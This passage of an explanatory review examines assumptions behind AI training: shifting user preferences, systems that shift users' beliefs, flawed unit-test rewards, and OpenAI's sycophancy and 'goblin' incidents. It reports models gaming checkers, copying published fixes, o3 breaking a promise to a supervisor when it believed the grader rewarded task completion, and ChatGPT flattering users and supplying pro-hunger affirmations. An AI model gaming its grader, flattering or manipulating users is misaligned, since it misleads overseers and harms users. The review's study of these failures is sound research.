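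Keswani and colleagues' design allows this comparison, but they report only a combined rate. Their data can't show why people changed. The most consistent participants came to rely increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what they believed. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle this and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. The study also lasted little more than a week, and laypeople's views on imaginary patients may not change the way users' views on chatbots do.

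There is less evidence on chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much better" than when they had called it "slightly better", and the researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences. Ten people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result is a reason to keep ratings of preference strength, which developers commonly discard.

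### Rising standards

The best evidence of change over a longer period comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers and vote without knowing which models wrote them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Visitors could vote that both answers were bad, and 17.1% of the votes were of this kind. For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

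Changes in who was voting can't explain all of this, because voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, using identifiers based on network addresses, became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues think people came to expect more as better models appeared. Harder questions are another possible cause, but the trend was still 1.30 points a month on easy, single-question English prompts. The public data don't include the prompts' text, so subtler changes in what people asked may have contributed.

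Preferences between the models were much more stable. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about two-thirds, with no trend during 2024. Its share had fallen in 2023, but that decline is based on a small number of votes on a few early models.

Training on comparisons may be less sensitive to rising standards than training on star ratings, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only score differences, which don't change if every score falls by the same amount. But preferences between individual answers may still change. Two chatbots can keep their ranking across thousands of prompts while people's taste in answer length, for example, changes.

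In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) suspected that people's standards also rise while they train an agent in a game. People may reward the agent for exploring at first and later expect it to reach the goal. Their method turns scores into comparisons, but only between moments within about five seconds of each other. As evidence of the shift, they report that the same person gave similar behavior very different scores, but noise could also explain this.

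### New requests and new answers

The prompts on Chatbot Arena also changed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the share in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and that mathematics and coding prompts became more common. The change was gradual enough that one month's prompts were often a fair guide to the next month's.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested how much such changes matter. They trained small language models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. GPT-4o then judged each model's answers against those of a model whose training data matched the test prompts. The similarity score in the table is 0.96 for two random samples of prompts and falls toward 0 as the prompts become less alike.

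| Difference between training and test prompts | Similarity | Loses to the matched rival | Beats the matched rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later periods | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Groups of users, by when they joined and how much they wrote | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The effect of time was mild. Models with older training data still won about 46% of their contests, excluding ties. The loss rate across groups of users was twice as high as across time periods, even though prompts differed less between groups than between periods. Something besides the prompts probably contributed, so this result is hard to interpret and needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

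Answers change as well, because newer models write differently from older ones and developers may reuse the outputs of earlier models as training data. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. They used mathematics problems with known solutions, so changing tastes could not affect the results. Every judge was less accurate on the newer answers.

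Part of that drop may occur only because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. The benefit of retraining is a cleaner measure because it compares two judges on the same answers. Judges retrained on newer answers were up to 7.6 percentage points more accurate than judges trained on older ones, and remained about as good at judging the older answers. Further training of an existing judge achieved most of this benefit for two of the three models tested. A developer who keeps using an old reward model is likely to see a similar loss of accuracy, even if users' preferences haven't changed.

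### Giving old labels less weight

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts DPO to changing preferences by giving older pairs less weight. Ordinary DPO treats the conflict between old and new labels as noise and fits the old labels if there are more of them. The weighted version did much better than ordinary DPO in tests with a strong shift in preferences and about as well when the shift was small.

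In a simple version of this scheme, a pair that is $t$ months old gets a weight of $0.9^t$, so a year-old pair counts 28% as much as a new one. If nothing has changed, this weighting wastes data, and labels collected evenly over two years give the developer only about as much information as 16 months of equally weighted labels.

Weighting data by its age also discards preferences that haven't changed. A user who used to like concise answers and now wants detailed ones still wants them to be accurate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system that becomes less certain only about the features on which its predictions have started to fail. The researchers tested it on 1,500 people's ratings of chatbot answers, after altering some of the preferences to simulate a shift. It did 3 to 10 points better than methods that forget everything at the same rate. Because the shift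 was simulated, this result shows that selective forgetting can work, but not how often real users change in this way.

When standards rise for all models together, a developer can measure the change and subtract it. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include a given model, then used it to correct the votes on that model. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

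An assistant that serves one person can learn from her corrections. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, prove that it needs to do so when her preferences switch. Suppose an assistant has learned that its user likes Coke, and she switches to Sprite. The assistant is confident, so it keeps bringing Coke without asking. If it ignores feedback after acting, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of requests, whereas updating its memory after the first mistake limits it to about one mistake per switch. Over 1,000 requests with four switches, that is about four mistakes instead of possibly hundreds.

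The proof assumes that the assistant asks questions beforehand only when it is unsure. An assistant that sometimes asked even when it was sure could also discover the switch. The guarantee of one mistake per switch assumes that each correction reveals what the user wants, and the kidney study suggests that this is optimistic. If 12% of a user's corrections were slips, an assistant that obeyed every correction immediately would often replace a correct memory with a wrong one. Waiting for two matching corrections in a row would reduce that risk to about 1.4% if slips are independent, but it would add one more mistake after each real switch.

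### Which preferences should count

Weighting recent labels more heavily assumes that later preferences are better. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant will order the food if it follows her latest preference and refuse if it follows her earlier one.

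Keswani and colleagues argue that the choice between earlier and later answers depends on why a preference changed. If participants simplified their decisions because they were tired, their earlier answers are the better guide. If they had worked out what mattered to them, their later answers are better. If they were still undecided, neither set is a good target, and the developer should keep asking.

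A developer could instead aim for considered preferences, meaning what a person would want after careful thought. This fits Alice's case fairly well, because she made her first request to overrule later ones. But someone has to decide how much thought is enough and what information she should have, and ordinary preference labels don't answer either question. Following the latest preference is a sensible default when a mistake is easy to reverse, such as the wrong drink, but it is harder to defend when someone has asked for help resisting her own later wishes.

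### Systems that influence their own judges

The choice becomes more difficult when the system can affect what people want. Carroll and colleagues extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning by letting the reward depend on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which the system's actions can change. Leaving out details of the environment, three possible objectives are

$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(a_t),\qquad U_{\text{real-time}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t),\qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$$

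Here $a_t$ is the system's action at step $t$, and $R_\theta(a_t)$ is how a person in state $\theta$ rates it. The person's state at step $t$ is $\theta_t$, starting at $\theta_0$ and ending at $\theta_H$.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he rates this at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates it at +100. Suppose that showing him nothing always scores 0 and that there are ten steps:

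| Whose rating counts | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 0 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 0 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 0 | 1,000 |

Only the initial Bob's ratings protect him. But if he starts out believing in conspiracy theories, the same objective rewards the system for keeping him a believer, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Retraining on his new ratings may not help, because a believer will ask for more conspiracy theories.

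Carroll and colleagues liken training recommender systems for clicks over time to the real-time objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They liken standard RLHF to the final objective, because labelers judge an answer after reading it. Anything in the answer that wins them over, including flattery and an authoritative tone, then raises the reward.

Making the system plan less far ahead is only a partial solution. Under the real-time objective, turning Bob into a believer is beneficial only from the third step, so a system that plans two steps ahead gains nothing from it. But clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system has to plan further ahead to avoid it.

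Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one allows only behavior that every possible version of the person would like at least as much as having no system, which in Bob's case means showing him nothing. They conclude that there may be no single correct objective, but note that people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

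These are constructed examples, and they don't show how often real systems learn to change people. In standard RLHF, the labelers and the users are mostly different people, so changing a user's tastes doesn't increase the policy's reward during training. The incentive is stronger when developers train on the reactions of people who keep using the product, especially if they reward results over weeks. The rise in standards on Chatbot Arena suggests that AI models as a group affect what people expect, but this could happen just because the models improve, without any of them learning to influence its judges.

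### Grade

The assumption that data stay the same is false. The mix of requests on Chatbot Arena changed substantially in less than two years, and AI judges trained on older answers lost enough accuracy on newer ones to make retraining worthwhile.

The assumption that preferences stay the same has been refuted for judgments of whether an answer is good enough. Developers who compare such ratings from different years could conclude that an unchanged model has become worse. The assumption is tolerable for comparisons between whole chatbots over several months. It is untested for comparisons between individual answers, because the available repeat tests lasted only days.

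The assumption that a chatbot doesn't change what its users want is also untested. A developer could test it by randomly assigning new users to either the current model or a version not trained on user feedback. Both groups would compare the same set of answers on their first day and again six months later. If the groups' preferences diverged by more than users' choices vary when they repeat the comparisons on the same day, the model would be the likely cause.

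## The assumption that passing the checks means the task is done

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each answer. Much of the appeal is that the right answer to a problem in arithmetic, for example, doesn't change from year to year or depend on a labeler's taste. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with a known one. In coding, it runs the model's code against unit tests, short programs that call the code with a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one.

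Suppose the task is to write a function that calculates how much of a deposit a landlord must return. One test enters a deposit of $1,000 with deductions of $200 and expects 800. Another enters no deductions and expects 1,000. The model writes eight versions, and each gets a reward of 1 if it passes both tests and 0 otherwise. A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then compares each version with the rest of the group:

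$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of version $i$, std is the standard deviation, and the advantage $A_i$ is how strongly training pushes the model toward that version. If three of the eight versions pass, each passing version gets an advantage of about 1.3 and each failing version gets about −0.8. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

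This method needs no labelers or reward model, so it avoids the assumptions about single scores, rational choice and honest labels. Many developers also thought it left little room for reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an earlier survey that argues this on the grounds that a model can't trick a compiler.

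But the method still assumes that the check is correct, that it covers the whole task, and that the model can't pass without doing the work. Each assumption can fail in the deposit example. A correct function that returns "$800" fails if the test expects a bare number. A function passes even if it returns −300 when the deductions exceed the deposit by $300, because neither test covers that case. A function that only stores the two expected results also passes, without calculating anything.

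A correct answer can come from bad reasoning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a check on the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation. This matters if the user relies on the explanation, though hardly at all if they only need the answer.

### How many passing solutions are wrong

Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are right, every right one passes, and 10% of the wrong ones pass too. Of 100 solutions, 30 right ones and 7 wrong ones pass, so 7 in 37, or about 19%, of the passing solutions are wrong. In general, the share is

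$$\frac{(1-p)\,\rho^+}{p\,(1-\rho^-)+(1-p)\,\rho^+}$$

where $p$ is the share of solutions that are right, $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong solutions that pass, and $\rho^-$ is the share of right solutions that fail.

A check that works well on easy tasks can work poorly on hard ones, because the share of passing solutions that are wrong depends heavily on how hard the task is. With the same check, about 1% of passing solutions are wrong when the model gets 90% of its solutions right, but 66% are wrong when it gets only 5% right.

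The kind of error depends on the kind of check. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare mathematical answers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because of formatting. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Unit tests more often accept wrong code. Some developers use AI judges where simple rules don't work well, and these judges also tend to accept too many answers. One accepted a third of the wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems.

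### Audits of coding tasks

The best-studied checks are the tests in SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real problems in open-source software. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and its patch (its change to the code) must pass hidden tests. Developers also train models on the same kind of task.

OpenAI had engineers screen the original SWE-bench tasks to create SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) later examined 138 of these that OpenAI's o3 model often failed. Most of the flaws it found were tests that rejected correct work. One test, for example, required a function to have a particular name that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it in *Separating signal from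 noise in coding evaluations*. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired that benchmark. *Veritas* (2026) audited other benchmarks by running correct and incorrect work through their official checks.

Other audits started from solutions that had passed. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had an AI agent look for requirements that each solution might violate and write tests for them. A new test counted only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task required the behavior it checked. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to tasks whose original tests were too weak. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined solutions that developers had used to train an open coding model because the solutions passed the tests.

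| Audit | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4% flawed |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 731 tasks | About 30% broken |
| Dan and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | The same 731 tasks | 66% repaired or removed |
| *Veritas*, Agents' Last Exam | 82 tasks | 27 accepted wrong work or rejected correct work |
| Yao and colleagues, five benchmarks | 4,487 passing solutions | 34.4% violated a requirement |
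| *UTBoost*, SWE-bench Verified | 584 passing solutions to 26 tasks with weak tests | 15.7% wrong |
| Rajan, training data | 873 passing solutions | 6.9% judged wrong |

Several of these figures sound worse than they are. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its model struggled with them, so the other 362 are probably better. Still, the flawed tasks among the 138 make up 16% of the full benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI estimated had problems. The 66% for SWE-Bench Pro includes more than 200 tasks that needed changes only to their grading scripts and related files. *UTBoost*'s rate applies only to tasks already known to have weak tests.

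The gap between Yao and colleagues' 34.4% and Rajan's 6.9% is harder to explain. Yao and colleagues counted a solution as wrong if it missed any requirement, including some that the description only implied. Rajan counted a solution as wrong only if it gave a wrong result in a case the description mentioned, and most of the tasks in that audit involved small bugs inserted on purpose. In both audits, AI models decided what the task required. When Rajan had a second model repeat the review, both models judged the same 6.4% of solutions wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% wrong. The true rate surely varies between collections of tasks, so a developer shouldn't apply either figure to a different collection.

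Models can also pass by finding the answer instead of working it out. Dan and colleagues report that one model copied published fixes from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved. With access to the site hosting the fixes blocked, only 237 of those 351 still passed. OpenAI found that several companies' models could reproduce SWE-bench Verified fixes from memory.

A patch may pass good tests and still be something nobody wants to use. The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, also reject code that is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover. When maintainers review AI-written patches that have passed the tests, they reject many.

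### What wrong passes do to training

If errors are random, training can tolerate a lot of them. Right solutions earn an average reward of $1-\rho^-$ and wrong ones earn $\rho^+$, so the difference is

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

In the earlier example, $J=0.9$. GRPO compares solutions with each other, so the speed of learning depends on $J$, and in theory learning is only about 10% slower than with a perfect check. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. However, a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

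Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In the earlier example, an honest attempt passes 37% of the time. A trick that always passes earns far more reward, so training favors it, and even a trick that works half the time does better than an honest attempt. Once 90% of the model's honest attempts are right, 91% of them pass, and the trick that works half the time does worse. Cheating therefore has the largest advantage on tasks the model can't yet do.

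Experiments fit this account. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. The model trained with it got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. In *Gaia2* (2026), a model in training learned to write output that confused the AI judge inside its checker, and the researchers stopped this by adding another check. A checker's low error rate at the start of training is therefore weak evidence that it will stay accurate, as it is for a reward model.

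Ordinary weak tests may do less harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 short programming tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 100 different tests per task. Zhang set out the main analysis in advance and repeated the training with five random seeds. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, and about half of the solutions they wrongly rewarded had real bugs. Yet the copy trained on the weak tests scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks, and Zhang could rule out a difference of more than about 0.75 points.

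The share of wrong passes stayed flat throughout training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so the model wasn't learning to exploit the weak tests. But Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, so the result is weak evidence about large models that work for hours and can inspect the files around them.

Developers also can't conclude that their checks are right just because training improves a model's scores. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped, and one possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems.

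### What exploiting checks teaches a model

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tests becomes less trustworthy in general. They used conditions close to those in which the company trains its products. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that models rewarded for exploiting checks in that study also misbehaved in situations unlike those they had trained on. One explanation is that such a model learns to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from the task.

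The Anthropic study also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the check is acceptable in this setting. The model may still exploit it, but it is no longer learning to go against its instructions. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy, because bad behavior can still spread to other situations. A separate Anthropic study found that the method's effect sometimes shrank with longer training and that it was hard to predict which prompts would work.

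Models trained to exploit checks don't always start misbehaving in other ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports some misbehavior in such models, but a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating scored 0% on the study's main measure of misalignment. The outcome probably depends on the model, the kind of cheating and how researchers test for harm.

Models can also learn to cheat from their training data. Gupta and Joshi describe six models trained on example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two began to cheat within the first 100 steps of later reinforcement learning. The other four cheated little or not at all.

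### Working for the reward or for the task

If the grader (the program or model that scores the output) rewards the right thing, a model whose goal is to do the task behaves the same way as one whose goal is to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, found a way to tell the two apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

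The researchers changed the model's belief about what the grader prefers and checked whether its behavior changed. Stating the preference in the prompt is unreliable because a capable model may recognize a test, so they trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described the preference.

The documents also had to describe a second party who wants the opposite. Otherwise, a model that learned that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it because it assumed users like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model. In one, the grader prefers style $f$ and, for example, OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The measure is

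$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader prefers } f)-R(\text{leadership prefers } f)$$

where $R$ is the share of outputs that use $f$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They first tried this on models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the gap always pointed to the correct party. On three other sets of tasks, it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

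They then measured four snapshots of o3 from a training run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favor grew during training, while gaps between other parties changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could complete its task only by using that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

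| Snapshot of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. When the late snapshot believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early one. An ordinary honesty test could therefore have made the late snapshot look like an improvement if the model recognized that it was being tested.

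Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained two open models in a setting where they learned to cheat on coding tests. The average gap on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The evidence for growth during normal training comes from a single run, mostly on short tasks. On some of those tasks, the increase was small or uncertain. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues add that a gap of zero on a new model would be hard to interpret, since the documents might have failed to change its beliefs.

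### How close a check can come to the goal

Formal proofs are the strongest checks available. A program such as Lean verifies every step, so a model can't pass with an argument that merely sounds convincing. But Lean can't verify whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks for formal proofs that reported 4,833 issues, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

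Imperfect translation into formal statements can still be good enough for training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, an AI system translated answers into formal statements and tried to prove them, and about 85% of the answers it accepted were right. Models trained with this check did about as well as models trained with known answers, averaging 35.4 against 35.6 in one comparison.

Less formal checks can work well too. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), an AI model wrote programs to check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. One of the researchers judged 177 of the results by hand. Of the 101 counterexamples the programs accepted, 99 were valid, and of the 76 they rejected, 74 were invalid.

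Good unit tests take more work, but little compared with training a large model. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-Bench Pro, less than an hour for each task they repaired or removed. When an engineer rewrote a task's description, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new description alone and pass the hidden tests. The team also graded each patch in a clean copy of the project, so nothing else the model had changed could affect the result.

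Even so, Rajan later had an AI model try to get wrong patches past the repaired tests, and it succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Ordinary solutions would be wrong less often than a deliberate attacker's, but reinforcement learning also searches for whatever passes, so the attacker's success rate may be the more relevant figure for training. Checks on scientific tasks held up better. Rajan's attacker failed on all 61 tasks in one such benchmark, although *Veritas* found that 3 of 70 tasks in a version of the same benchmark accepted corrupted results.

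### Grade

The assumption is false for unit tests on realistic coding tasks. About a third of the passing solutions in the largest audit missed a requirement. A model that learns to exploit a check's errors can also lose nearly all of its ability to do the task.

The narrower claim that ordinary weak tests do little harm to training is acceptable for small models that write short programs. It has not been tested for large models working on long tasks. For those, Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checks but no training experiments.

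The assumption is tolerable for mathematics problems with known answers if only the final answer matters, because the usual checking error is to reject a correct answer, which mostly slows learning. It is also tolerable for formal proofs if someone has confirmed that the formal statements match the intended problems.

The o3 snapshots had no safety training, so it is still untested whether a released model that passes its checks is pursuing the task or the reward. A developer could start by having experts examine a few hundred passing solutions from the beginning of training and a few hundred from the end, on the same tasks. If a larger share of the later solutions is wrong, the model is probably learning to exploit the check.

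## Two ChatGPT incidents traced to reward signals

A released chatbot depends on many assumptions at once, which makes them harder to isolate than in an experiment that tests one at a time. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases where rewards unintentionally changed ChatGPT's behavior. An update in April 2025 made it flatter users, and later models often mentioned goblins.

Both accounts come from OpenAI. Outsiders saw the behavior but can't check the rewards, the training data or most of the figures. The accounts include some embarrassing admissions, which makes them more believable, but OpenAI chose which causes to look for and which results to publish.

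### An update that flattered people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Engineers tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated that model before release. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each answer on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users liked it, and the weight given to each signal affected how the final model behaved.

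The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, relying on the assumption that what users approve of is good for them. This is a reasonable starting point because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the person who clicks it, unlike a hired labeler, asked the question.

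OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the combined model:

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Nothing about flattery, which they didn't measure |
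| A/B test (some users get the new model, others the old one) | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the new model |

These checks missed sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while, and its written guidelines for model behavior discourage sycophancy, but no release test measured it. The uneasy testers didn't name it either, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to the testers' unease.

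The release began on April 24 and reached everyone the next day. ChatGPT started to praise virtually any idea and even supported people's delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and received them.

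By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

### Why the checks missed it

On April 29, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Suppose an angry tenant tells ChatGPT that she will stop paying rent until her landlord apologizes. An answer that encourages her may get a thumbs-up within seconds, but that rating won't reflect any eviction notice she receives six weeks later.

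The fuller account of May 2 adds that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This could happen even if each change is harmless alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old rewards score a careful answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. The careful answer still leads by 0.6 with any one change but trails by 0.2 with all three, so an engineer who tested each change separately would miss the problem. If the drift penalty has $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the careful answer over the flattering one by about 400 with one change and divides them by about 7 with all three.

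A simpler explanation is that the thumbs reward alone may have been enough to cause the problem. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so this doesn't show that each was harmless. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the two explanations. It could have retrained the model three times, leaving out a different change each time, and measured sycophancy in each version.

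The A/B test had a different weakness, which was that it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as the new reward did. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on these ratings makes the model more flattering, and the new model then does better in the A/B test for the same reason. Adding more users to the test wouldn't reveal this error, because the test and the reward share it.

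User feedback did help expose the problem within days of the full release. People could then describe in words what was wrong and compare their experiences, and an average of clicks doesn't contain that information. So the incident is evidence against treating quick approval as a measure of benefit, but not against listening to users.

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This would help in the case of the tenant's eviction notice, but it could also reward a system for changing what people want, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob.

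The later account focuses on release decisions. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when the A/B results look good. These changes are sensible, but a sycophancy test detects only sycophancy, so it wouldn't have caught the goblin problem.

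### Where the goblins came from

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company investigated again.

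The goblin mentions clustered among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

That alone doesn't show that a reward was responsible. Nerdy's system prompt called for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's outputs for the same task during reinforcement learning. Suppose the model answers the deposit question eight times, and in two answers it calls the landlord's deductions "little goblins". If those two get an average reward of 0.8 and the other six get 0.7, the uplift for mentioning goblins is 0.1. All eight answer the same question, so the topic can't explain the difference.

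The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been around 50%.

The comparison doesn't prove that the reward favored the words themselves, because answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. OpenAI could check this by replacing "little goblins" with "little problems" and scoring the answers again. The distinction makes little difference for training, since the policy learns to produce whatever the high-scoring answers have in common.

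### From one personality to the next model

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, and assumed that it would affect only Nerdy answers. But the same parameters produce every personality. OpenAI found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. If the rate in Nerdy answers had gone from 1% to 5%, for example, the rate elsewhere might have gone from 0.02% to 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% is still low, but other responses outnumbered Nerdy ones 39 to 1, and they accounted for a third of all goblin mentions.

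Reusing model outputs for training probably spread the habit further. Developers often use a model's answers as fine-tuning examples in later training. If a reward has made mentions of goblins more common, some of those examples will include them, and the next round of training will teach them as ordinary good writing. The model then mentions goblins more often, and those answers can become examples in turn. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

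A loop like this can persist after the reward that caused it is removed. Suppose the reward triples the rate of goblins in each of three generations, and each generation starts where the last one ended. A rate of 0.1% becomes 2.7%. Removing the reward then prevents it from raising the rate further, but the goblins already in the data stay there until someone removes them.

OpenAI therefore needed more than one fix. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy.

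This increase shows that the habit no longer depended on the personality. The reward may also have affected GPT-5.5's training directly, so the increase doesn't measure how much of the spread came from reused outputs.

OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Users soon found the instruction, as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* describes. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblin references restored.

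### When a habit stays where it was trained

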